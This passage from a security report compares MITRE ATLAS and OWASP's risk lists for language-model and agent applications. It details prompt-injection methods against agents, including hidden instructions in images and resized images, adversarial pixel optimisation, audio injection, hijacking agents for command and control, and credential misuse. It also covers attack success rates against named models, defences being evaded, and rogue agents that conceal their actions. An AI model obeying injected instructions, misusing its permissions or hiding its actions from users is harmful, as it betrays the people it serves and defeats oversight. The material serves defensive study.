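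MITRE says that it discovered seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table lists 14 techniques without identifying those seven. Six of the 14 were already in ATLAS by September 2025: prompt injection, context poisoning, changing an agent's configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration, collecting data from AI services, and exfiltration through a tool. The new ones must be among the other eight, which include escaping from the sandbox to the host computer and harvesting credentials through tools. "Unique" is also too strong, since MITRE adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. It labels supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through a tool as realized and the rest as demonstrated.

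### Are agent attacks still missing from ATLAS?

In a draft published in March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argued that ATLAS lacked several agent behaviours, including command and control (how an attacker sends orders to a system they have already compromised) and movement from one agent to another.

The current matrix addresses the draft's criticism about command and control. The tactic dates from April 2024, so the draft can only have been right about the techniques under it. These now include MITRE's *AI Agent*, which covers abuse of an agent on the victim's own system. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent fetch commands and carry them out with its tools. The attacker can keep control by changing the agent's configuration or poisoning its context, and may tell it not to report its actions to the user. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw worked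 in much the same way. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent*, an online copy of the ATLAS entry, lists the technique's maturity as "demonstrated".

PromptRiskDB lists a second technique, AI Service API, as realized. In this technique, the attacker hides commands in normal traffic to an AI service and doesn't need to hijack an agent. The entry is based on SesameOp, malware that used an OpenAI API for this purpose. ATLAS probably added that case before the Alliance's draft appeared, because Zenity gives it a lower case number than the four OpenClaw cases from February.

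ATLAS is less clear about movement between agents. It has had a Lateral Movement tactic since October 2025, and MITRE's *Lateral Movement* describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. This covers an attacker reaching an agent, but not using that agent to take over another. *SoK* also lists an ATLAS entry called "autonomous AI agent communication", with two sub-techniques. The name suggests that the entry covers messages between agents, which may or may not include takeovers.

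Another study from March 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the Alliance. It ranks the exploitation of trust between agents among the areas ATLAS covers best, and finds strong coverage of prompt injection that spreads from agent to agent. Both views are defensible. Suppose the shop's chatbot summarises the fraudster's email for a second agent that issues refunds, and the summary includes his instruction to pay him. An analyst can record the second step in ATLAS as indirect prompt injection, because the instruction was in something the refund agent read. But the label would be the same if the instruction had come from a web page, so it doesn't show that one agent compromised another.

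A new entry may not have a known defence. For example, PromptRiskDB's copy of the technique for using an agent for command and control lists no mitigations.

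## How do OWASP's lists divide language-model risks from agent risks?

ATLAS maps the stages of an attack, whereas OWASP publishes short ranked lists of risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on secure software. Its Top 10 lists help developers and security staff set priorities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains. The lists have no legal force, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

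OWASP has two Top 10 lists for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications first came out in 2023, and OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. The separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications has had one edition, which OWASP (2025) dates to 9 December 2025. The year in a list's title can be later than its publication year. The "2025" language-model list came out in November 2024, and the agentic list "for 2026" came out in December 2025.

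### The language-model list in 2025 and 2026

The table follows the 2026 order in an article that SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP. OWASP ranks the risks mainly by a vote of practitioners. In 2026, it used incident records to adjust the vote for the first time.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong | Change of scope in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | Adds attacks through images and audio, and through stored memory |
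| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through an unauthorised channel | Treats logs, tool inputs and even response times as possible channels |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | A model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs does damage | Refers readers to the agentic list |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or other component from outside is faulty or malicious | Adds model files that turn out not to match their description |
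| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | Adds fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use makes the system unavailable or very expensive | Stresses attacks that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but credible output leads to a bad decision | Adds false output that other software acts on |
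| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | Users extract text that the developer meant only for the model | Covers all such text, not just the system prompt |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the index that an application searches for relevant documents let someone plant or extract information | None |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Adds insecure code written by AI assistants |

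Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose in the ranking, and Improper Output Handling fell. The other six entries kept their order relative to one another, so Supply Chain dropped from third to fourth only because Excessive Agency moved above it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb on the list, but it rose three places, while Unbounded Consumption rose four.

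The new order also changes what OWASP's codes mean. As Respan warns, LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is now Unbounded Consumption, so a test report that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous.

OWASP put new kinds of attack into existing entries. Respan says OWASP did this because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list. NSFOCUS instead gave multimodal injection its own entry. OWASP also covers attacks through images, but a comparison of the headings alone would not show this.

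### Three changes of scope

Excessive Agency rose although its definition hardly changed. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, it is the weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to go wrong. It therefore covers accidents as well as attacks, unlike NIST's taxonomy. The cause is usually one or more of three kinds of excess:

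- *Functionality:* a tool for reading documents can also delete them.
- *Permissions:* a tool that only needs to read a database logs in with an account that can also change it.
- *Autonomy:* a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

One of OWASP's examples is nearly the same as the shop's case, except that the assistant only needs to read and summarise the mailbox. The attack works because its mail tool can also send messages. Invicti says the entry rose because more companies are giving models such tools.

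Hidden Context Exposure replaced an entry that dealt only with the system prompt. An application may also supply the model with tool descriptions, extracts from company policy and other text that users never see. If the shop's hidden instructions let the chatbot approve refunds below £50, a fraudster who extracts them knows to ask for £49. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover this text and to keep passwords and access keys out of it. It also advises against relying on hidden instructions as the only control over what a user may do. Invicti reports that the severity ranges from informational to critical, because the leaked text may help with a more serious attack.

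Prompt Injection now covers instructions in an image or audio file. It also covers instructions that the system saves and reads again later, which ATLAS lists separately as context poisoning. After such an attack, staff have to find and delete the saved text.

### The ten agent risks

The entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The names below are the final ones, as listed in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025). Some of OWASP's own material still uses draft names, such as "Agent Behavior Hijack" for the first entry.

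| Code | Entry | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious text in an email or document replaces the agent's task with the attacker's |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or leaks credentials that give it too much authority |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious tool, prompt or other component from outside |
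| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or documents affects its later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads as other agents act on it |
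| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident but misleading explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose while appearing to work normally |

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that incidents shaped these entries. For Goal Hijack, they cite EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant in which the attacker emails a company a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it collects earlier emails and attachments and sends them outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything. For Unexpected Code Execution, the example is Auto-GPT, an early agent that visited a web page and followed an instruction there to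 download and run a script, which let the attacker's code escape its container.

The evidence is thinner for other entries. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for only six of the ten. Sotiropoulos illustrates the other four (identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and human trust) with scenarios. In his example of a cascade, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by isolating the network and shutting down services. This scenario is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a documented case.

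### The longer list of agent threats

The Top 10 builds on *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a taxonomy that OWASP published in February 2025 and revised when the Top 10 came out. Its first version had 15 threats, with codes from T1 to T15. *Agent Security*, a review of the subject, sorts them into groups:

- *Core system:* memory poisoning, resource overload and unexpected code execution.
- *Behaviour:* cascading hallucinations, manipulation of the agent's goals, and misaligned or deceptive behaviour.
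- *Access and identity:* privilege compromise and identity spoofing.
- *Operation and monitoring:* tool misuse, actions that nobody can trace, and attacks that overwhelm human reviewers.

Another group deals with systems of several agents.

Two of these threats, resource overload and untraceable actions, have no entry of their own in the agentic Top 10. Resource overload closely matches Unbounded Consumption in the language-model list, but untraceable actions have no close match there.

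The two lists number similar risks differently, so their codes are easy to confuse. T1, memory poisoning, corresponds most closely to ASI06, while ASI01 is closest to T6, goal manipulation. Iternal's *CISO Field Guide* (2026) warns readers not to merge the lists and describes its own mapping between them as a best fit. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* continues the T numbering to T47.

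NSFOCUS probably adapted several of the risks it added in January 2026 from OWASP's longer list, which came out 11 months earlier. Their names are almost the same as OWASP's, including "Cascading Hallucination Attack" and "Intent Disruption & Goal Manipulation" (OWASP has "Intent Breaking" instead of "Intent Disruption"). If NSFOCUS did adapt them, the overlap does not show that the two organisations identified the same dangers independently.

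### When does a model become an actor?

In the 2026 edition of its language-model list, OWASP distinguishes between a model as a component and a model as an actor. A component produces output inside an application, such as a summary for a clerk to read. An actor can call tools, carries memory between sessions and affects other systems. The language-model list covers components, and the agentic list covers actors.

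Once a model becomes an actor, using both lists is safer than using only the agentic one, because a model with tools is still vulnerable to the risks on the language-model list. Cyber Security News reports that teams should use both at that point. Respan says that the risk "moves to" the agentic list, but it also reports that OWASP advises people to read both.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests classifying a system by asking whether it can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. Many systems will have only one or two of these features. OWASP describes an actor as having all three, and the published accounts don't make clear whether a system with fewer qualifies.

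The language-model list also covers some agent risks. Excessive Agency, its third-ranked risk, applies only to models that can take actions, and the revised Prompt Injection entry covers stored memory and the actions of agents. The language-model list includes the danger of giving a model too much power, while the agentic list describes in more detail what can go wrong when a model has that power.

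### A support assistant with one refund tool

A simpler version of the shop's chatbot would be a borderline case. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can call one tool, which takes an order number and an amount and pays a refund. It runs no code and works with no other agents. The answers to Mend.io's questions are mixed, because the chatbot has a tool and can write to the payment system but keeps nothing between sessions.

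A fraudster who bought something for £40 writes to a shop's AI assistant that the manager has approved a £400 refund, and the assistant pays it. Several entries in OWASP's lists could apply, depending on how the shop built the system.

| Circumstance | Language-model list (2026) | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| The message replaces the shop's refund rules with the fraudster's instruction | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
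| The assistant can pay large refunds without anyone's approval | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| The tool uses an account that can refund any customer's order | Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| The payment system accepts the £400 without comparing it with the price | Improper Output Handling | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| The fraudster first extracts the refund rules from the hidden instructions | Hidden Context Exposure | No close match |
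| A clerk approves the refund because the assistant wrote that it had checked the order | Misinformation | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |

If the shop's refund tool came from another company and was malicious, the supply-chain entries in both lists would apply too. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures and Unexpected Code Execution would not apply, because the assistant doesn't communicate with other agents and can't run code.

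If the assistant misread an honest complaint and paid £400 by mistake, Excessive Agency and Tool Misuse would still apply, but Prompt Injection and Goal Hijack would not. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* lists both ambiguous instructions and prompt injection among the causes of Tool Misuse.

Although the table names many risks, the shop would need only a few fixes. OWASP recommends that the system behind a tool, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. The payment system could check that the order belongs to the customer and that total refunds on it never exceed the price. These checks would stop the £400 payment whether an attack or an error caused it. A clerk could approve larger refunds, as long as he checked the order itself, not just the assistant's summary.

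Capping each refund at £50 would not be enough without a limit on the number of refunds, because 100 of them would still cost the shop £5,000. Sotiropoulos similarly points out that Tool Misuse can consist of a series of actions that are each within the rules.

### The overlap between agency, tools and identity

Excessive Agency is a design flaw, so it exists before anything goes wrong. If the shop installs a refund tool that can also delete orders, the assistant has Excessive Agency from the first day. Tool Misuse happens when the agent uses a tool harmfully, even if the tool is necessary and the agent stays within its permissions. The refund assistant must be able to pay refunds, so the shop can't remove this risk by taking the tool away.

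Identity and Privilege Abuse concerns the authority under which an agent acts. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful access key for GitHub, a site where developers store code. When it hands a task to an agent that should have much less authority, it passes along the key too. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private code repository public, and the key lets it do so. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its authority at the request of someone who has none.

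An independent online guide separates the entries by their remedies. Its page *ASI02 Tool Misuse* recommends addressing Excessive Agency by reducing what the agent can do, and Tool Misuse by restricting how it uses each tool. The page *ASI03 Identity Privilege Abuse* adds that an agent can have exactly the right tools and still use them under the wrong identity.

The distinction is useful, but OWASP's own text does not divide the risks so cleanly. Its examples of Excessive Agency already include a tool that should open one user's files but logs in with an account that can open everyone's, which is an identity problem. Another example is a tool that is meant to run one command but does not block others, which is a problem of how the agent can use the tool. In the other direction, TechRepublic lists excessive privilege as a cause of Tool Misuse. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*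 links both tool misuse and privilege compromise, from OWASP's longer list, to Excessive Agency.

A company that has dealt thoroughly with Excessive Agency has therefore addressed much of the other two entries. It must still look for harmful uses of tools it can't remove and for credentials passed between agents.

### Why OWASP keeps two lists

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP's project had already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper into agent security. In OWASP's press release for the agentic list (2025), Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, said that agents had moved from experiments to real use and brought "a different class of threats". He said that OWASP would keep updating the language-model list and align the two lists. Rock Lambros, a member of the agentic team, said in the same release that earlier work dealt with single interactions with a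 model, whereas agents can plan, persist and delegate work across tools and systems.

This argument is strongest for risks that need several agents or a long series of actions. A forged message between agents, for example, has no real equivalent in a chatbot that only answers questions. The argument is weaker for Goal Hijack, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives as an example of a risk with no single-turn equivalent. Attackers usually hijack an agent's goal through prompt injection, which also works on a chatbot in a single exchange. The main difference is in the consequences, because the agent may carry out a whole plan before anyone notices.

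Having two lists also lets a company whose chatbot has no tools skip the agentic list, which covers risks it doesn't have. A company with agents still needs the language-model list, because the agentic list has no separate entry for runaway costs, one of the risks that rose furthest in 2026.

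## Why do images, audio and video widen the attack surface?

If the shop lets customers send photos of damaged goods or voice messages, the fraudster can put his instruction in a photo or recording instead of in an email's text. OWASP treats both as prompt injection, but a shop that has tested and filtered only text may have no protection against either.

### How a model takes in pictures and sound

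Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A multimodal model handles other data similarly. Typically, an encoder divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another component converts these lists into the form the model uses for text, and the model processes words and patches as one sequence. For sound, the encoder works on short stretches of audio.

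Sun, Chang and colleagues argue in *SoK: The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models* that projecting different kinds of data into a shared space significantly increases the attack surface. NVIDIA, which has studied attacks on such systems, says OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini work this way, with no separate step that turns images or audio into text.

A text filter checks for suspicious wording, but a multimodal model may never turn an image or recording into text that the filter can check. Schneider explains in *Multimodal prompt injection* that an instruction in an image or recording can therefore influence the model before a text filter can check it.

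Some systems transcribe speech and give the model only the transcript, so a filter can check everything the model receives. The risk returns if the model also gets the original recording but the filter checks only the transcript, because the recording may contain something the transcript leaves out.

### Text inside an image

The simplest attack is to write an instruction in a picture. Multimodal models can read it because they are built to read receipts, forms and screenshots. The text can be hard for people to see. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that used faint text in screenshots and small or low-contrast text in medical images.

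A model that can read an instruction won't necessarily obey it. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* that models may treat text in an image as part of a document, perhaps because their training includes fewer instructions in images than in text. If so, the model would give the instruction in the fraudster's photo less weight than a competing typed request.

### Small changes optimised to steer the model

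An attacker can also steer a model without writing any words in the image. He makes many small changes to the pixels, which he calculates so that the model will produce an output of his choice. The usual way to state the problem is:

minimise L(f(x + δ, p), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

- *x* is the original image, as a list of colour values.
- *δ* (delta) is the list of changes, and *δᵢ* is the change to value number *i*.
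- *p* is the user's text prompt, which the attacker leaves alone.
- *f* is the model, and *f(x + δ, p)* is its response to the altered image and the prompt, expressed as probabilities for each possible token.
- *y* is the output that the attacker wants, such as a particular tool call.
- *L* is the loss, a number that falls as the model gives *y* a higher probability.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one value.

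Colour values usually run from 0 to 255. If ε is 8, a value of 100 can end up between 92 and 108, a difference that most people wouldn't notice. The attacker starts with no changes and calculates whether raising or lowering each value would reduce the loss. He moves every value slightly in that direction and repeats the process, cutting back any change that exceeds ε.

This works well on images because their colour values are almost continuous. Each value can change by a tiny amount, and millions of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A photo of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values to adjust, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Words can't be adjusted slightly. The same calculation may show that moving the embedding of "send" a little in some direction would reduce the loss, but there is probably no word at that point. The attacker has to replace whole tokens,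 and the calculation is a poor guide to the effect of doing so.

The attacker needs access to the model's internals to make the calculation, and the owners of most commercial models keep these private. He can instead optimise the image on a model whose parameters are public and hope that it also works on his target. Chen and colleagues tried three methods of this kind on six models. Two never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the changes, and the third succeeded in at most 10% of tasks on any model.

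They suggest that the attack is hard to transfer because there are so many possible outputs. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible answers, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible ten-token answers. A tool call with one mistake may also fail to run. For now, optimised images are probably a greater danger to companies that use models with public parameters.

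### Images that change when software resizes them

Software often shrinks a large image before the model receives it, and an attacker can design an image that shows an instruction only after this step. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration of this attack by the security company Trail of Bits.

Suppose the software shrinks an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. The attacker needs to change only the pixels that will be kept. These look like slight noise in the full image because they are scattered among 15 times as many ordinary pixels, but they form letters when the image shrinks and they end up next to one another. Other resizing methods blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to work out how much each one will contribute.

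The customer or clerk sees the full-size image, while the model receives a smaller, resized copy. A filter that runs before resizing also never checks the copy the model receives. The shop could run its checks on the resized copy and show it to staff.

Attackers can exploit video in a similar way, because software often passes the model only some of the frames. At 30 frames a second, each frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, so a viewer could easily miss an instruction that appears in only one. The attacker would have to know or guess which frames the software selects. A video's soundtrack can also carry an instruction.

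### Instructions split between modalities

An attacker can also divide an instruction between text and an image. The fraudster's email might ask the chatbot to process a refund using the details in the attached picture, which might contain only an amount and an account number. A filter that checks the email and picture separately could find nothing wrong with either, so it would have to consider them together, as the model does. NVIDIA's researchers have looked for attacks that need no hidden text and rely on the model's ability to reason across several types of input.

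Chen and colleagues tested a combined attack on a simulated OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel. The attacker's text message was written to look as if the untrusted material had ended and the agent's owner was now speaking. The accompanying image supplied a command to overwrite one of the agent's configuration files. Across 100 target commands, adding the image to the text raised the success rate from 0% to 90% against GPT-5.5 and from 32% to 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then used one of the images, with a text message, to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script.

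The experiment shows that the combination is dangerous, but not how much the image contributed. Chen and colleagues report no result for the image alone in this setting, and the image used a different kind of wording from the text-only attack.

### How newer models fare

VPI-Bench, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025, was an early set of tests for agents that operate a computer. Its pop-ups, emails and chat messages openly stated the malicious task. Chen and colleagues tested attacks in this style on newer models and found them much less effective than their own method. Their method uses an image that contains the start of the attacker's desired answer and asks the model to begin with it. The model can do this and still answer the user's question, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it to abandon the user's request.

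Each model received 100 images of documents, each with an ordinary question from a user. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model produce an exact tool call. In another, the attacker tried to extract a piece of fictitious personal information that the developer had instructed the model not to reveal. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Tool call, VPI-Bench style | Tool call, new method, one attempt | Tool call, new method, optimised | Personal data, new method, optimised |
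|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 47 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 47 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 85 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 78 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 29 | 85 | 82 |

The attacker optimised each attack by rewriting the words in the image, not by adjusting its pixels. In each round, one language model proposed 32 versions and another scored the target's responses. The next round built on the best version, for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 attempts at each task. The typical successful attack on Claude Opus 4.7 took 17 rounds, or about 540 attempts, while attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro often succeeded in the first round.

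A single attempt to trigger a tool call rarely worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so a test with fixed images would have made both look safe. The success rates for optimised images are closer to the risk from an attacker who can repeatedly refine images on the same model. An attacker without that access would do worse. Images that Chen and colleagues optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

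It was also hard to hide the text from people. At the lowest contrast with the page, the success rate for tool calls fell from 47% to zero on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The setup may also have favoured the attacker because the image arrived in the user's message. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well when an agent receives the image as tool output, since developers train models to give tool output less authority.

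*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports much lower figures from a public competition, where attacks succeeded in 3.13% of chats with agents that operate a computer. The rate ranged from 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scenarios required models that can process images, but the rates don't separate attacks delivered through images from other attacks.

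The competition also counted successes per chat, whereas Chen and colleagues counted tasks in which any of up to 1,600 attempts succeeded. Even a 1.1% success rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker, who would have a 67% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67).

*MIRAGE* (2026) tests agents that operate phones by placing instructions in plausible user-generated content on an app's screen, using 1,111 samples and five models. The attacker only has to post something that the agent will see. The study also tests whether a filter for visual quality can detect the altered screens, which matters because crude lettering would give many attacks away.

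### Attacks through sound

Sound is also a nearly continuous input, so an attacker can optimise small changes to a recording as they would to an image. In the formula, *x* would be the list of sound measurements. The attacker can also simply speak an instruction, or play one in the background while the user is talking.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests injected audio that accompanies legitimate sound. It checks whether 11 agents, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Audio and several Qwen models, carry out the user's request and the attacker's instruction. It also tests the attacks in physical settings and asks people how noticeable they are. The physical tests matter because the room and microphone can distort sound from a loudspeaker before it reaches the model, while an image file can arrive unchanged.

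*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies changes to audio that people can't hear and that are meant to work whatever the user asks. It averages the verdicts of three language models to decide whether an attack succeeded. This is a weaker measure than a record of an agent's actions, because a model can sound as if it has obeyed without taking any action.

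### Why defences fail

Chen and colleagues tried seven simple defences on their optimised images. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the tool-call attack still succeeded against four of them.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Tell the model to call only tools that the user asks for | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Shrink the image and enlarge it again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
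| Add a copy of the image's text with suspected instructions removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Add a full copy of the text, marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

No defence worked well on all three models. Shrinking the image protected GPT-5.5 best, probably because it blurred the attacker's text, but in an attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, resizing is the step that reveals the hidden instruction. The filtered copy of the text did little to protect GPT-5.5 because the model still received the original image, which contained the attacker's instruction.

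These figures probably flatter the defences. Chen and colleagues optimised the images against undefended models and didn't let the attacker adapt to each defence.

Zhang and colleagues built 180 web pages by combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a false sign-in page, and granting a permission. The pop-ups looked ordinary, for example asking visitors to confirm they were human, and the button's true destination appeared only in the page's code. A defence that examines screenshots therefore couldn't detect where the button led. They tested two kinds of agent, one that receives only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. They ran each page three times for each pairing of defence and agent, for a total of 540 runs per pairing.

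With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs on the screenshot agent and 89.3% on the other. The best defence, a detector called SnapGuard, cut these rates to 24.3% and 15.9%. When the attacker had up to ten rounds to revise each pop-up and the page's background using feedback from the defence, the rates rose to 78.3% and 80.6%. Much of SnapGuard's early success was due to chance. Most of its alarms came from a measure of image complexity, which plain borders around the screenshots happened to trigger. Across all the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on each kind of agent.

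The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial models. The definition of success also favored the attacker, since typing anything on the false sign-in page counted, even if the agent didn't submit it. The gap between fixed and adapted attacks is still informative because both were tested with the same model and definition.

Some defences stopped attacks by interrupting legitimate work. DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's request, raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs on the agent with the list of page elements. After Zhang and colleagues retrained another detector on their attack pages, it blocked every attack but raised alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the same agent and 38.9% for the other. This test seems to have used only the fixed pages, since the detector's success rates before retraining match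 those from the fixed test.

Sun and colleagues compared 15 defences and found that filters around the model showed more promise than changes to the model itself. This fits the advice for the shop's £400 refund. A payment system that checks the order and the price can refuse the refund whether the fraudster's instruction came in an email, a photo or a voice message.

### A route or a category?

OWASP's language-model list includes images and recordings among the routes for prompt injection. Schneider quotes OWASP's 2025 guidance warning of instructions in images, audio and video that get past text-only filters, so the 2026 edition probably expanded the subject instead of introducing it. Invicti describes this route as increasingly viable and mostly undefended.

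OWASP's choice groups attacks that exploit the same flaw, the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data. It also makes gaps in testing hard to see. A company could try 500 malicious text prompts and no images, and still report that it had tested for Prompt Injection. A count of prompt injection incidents wouldn't show how many came from images.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) answered "No" to whether OWASP covered multimodal threats, despite the guidance that Schneider quotes. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, and they gave Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on every point they compared.

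NSFOCUS lists multimodal injection as a separate entry, which can help teams remember to test images and sound, but the entry describes links between several kinds of data. The email that refers to an attached picture fits that description well. A photo that contains the whole instruction fits less well, and an analyst might reasonably classify it as environment injection. If so, a count of attacks listed under multimodal injection would miss some of the simplest image attacks. A separate entry can also lead teams to think the attack needs its own remedy, although limits on refunds would help against both text and image attacks.

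Sun and colleagues do not use modality as a category, even though their taxonomy covers only multimodal models. They sort attacks by the information flow the attacker targets, such as the model's predictions, its training or an agent's memory. An analyst could keep both kinds of information by recording the type of attack and its carrier separately, for example as "indirect prompt injection" and "image".

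### Attacks and output risks

The other two multimodal entries in NSFOCUS's matrix, Multi-modal Content Compliance Risk and Cross-modal Hallucination, concern a model's output. An example of the first is a caption and a picture that might each seem harmless but are abusive together. In the second, the shop's chatbot might describe a lamp as intact but attach a picture with the crack circled.

Neither problem requires an attacker, and both need different checks from those that stop an injection. A filter on the finished caption and picture might catch abusive content, but it wouldn't stop a photo from triggering a refund, because the harmful result is a payment rather than content.

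Cisco's framework separates technical threats from harmful content more clearly than NSFOCUS's does. One part covers the threats, and the other lists 25 categories of harmful content, which can appear in text, images, video or audio. Only one of NSFOCUS's three entries describes an attack on the system's input, though readers could take all three for multimodal attacks.

An output failure can still result from an attack. The fraudster might alter a photo of an intact lamp so that the chatbot describes it as broken and recommends a refund. The false description would look the same as an ordinary error, so the shop would have to keep both the original photo and the resized version the model received to find out whether there had been an attack.

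## Why do tools, memory and delegation widen the attack surface?

The harm an instruction hidden in a photo or an email can do depends on the system around the model. A chatbot with no tools can only give a bad answer, but an agent with tools may pay out money or send letters to a stranger. If the agent also saves notes or hands work to other agents, the attack can continue after the conversation ends.

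### One task, eight points of attack

Suppose the shop's agent can search the inbox, look up orders, check a courier's website, pay refunds and send mail. A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, and a clerk tells the agent to deal with it. The software that runs the agent sends the model the clerk's request and a description of every available tool. Each time the model calls a tool, the software feeds the result back to the model without telling the user, as Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026).

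An attacker can interfere at several points in this loop.

| Point of attack | In the lamp case | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop's standing rules and the clerk's request | Change the file that holds the rules, or pose as a clerk |
| Retrieved material | The customer's email and older letters found by a search | Send an email that contains an instruction |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains what each tool does | Add an instruction to the description |
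| Tool results | The courier's tracking page | Put false facts or instructions on the page |
| Memory | A saved note on how to treat broken goods | Get the agent to save a false rule |
| Credentials | The keys to the mailbox and the payment system | Steal the keys, or get the agent to use them |
| Other agents | A second agent that pays refunds | Reach it through the first agent's summary |
| Installed components | A courier plug-in from another company | Publish a malicious version |

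Some of these points are easier to reach than others. Anyone with an email address can put text into the shop's inbox, but changing the standing rules requires access to the shop's files. A malicious plug-in takes more work than an email, but it could affect every shop that installs it.

### How an attacker borrows permissions

An agent has the same weakness as the simpler chatbot, because the shop's rules and the customer's email reach the model as one continuous text. The software can mark where the email begins and ends, but Rescorla explains that these markers are not enough to prevent injection.

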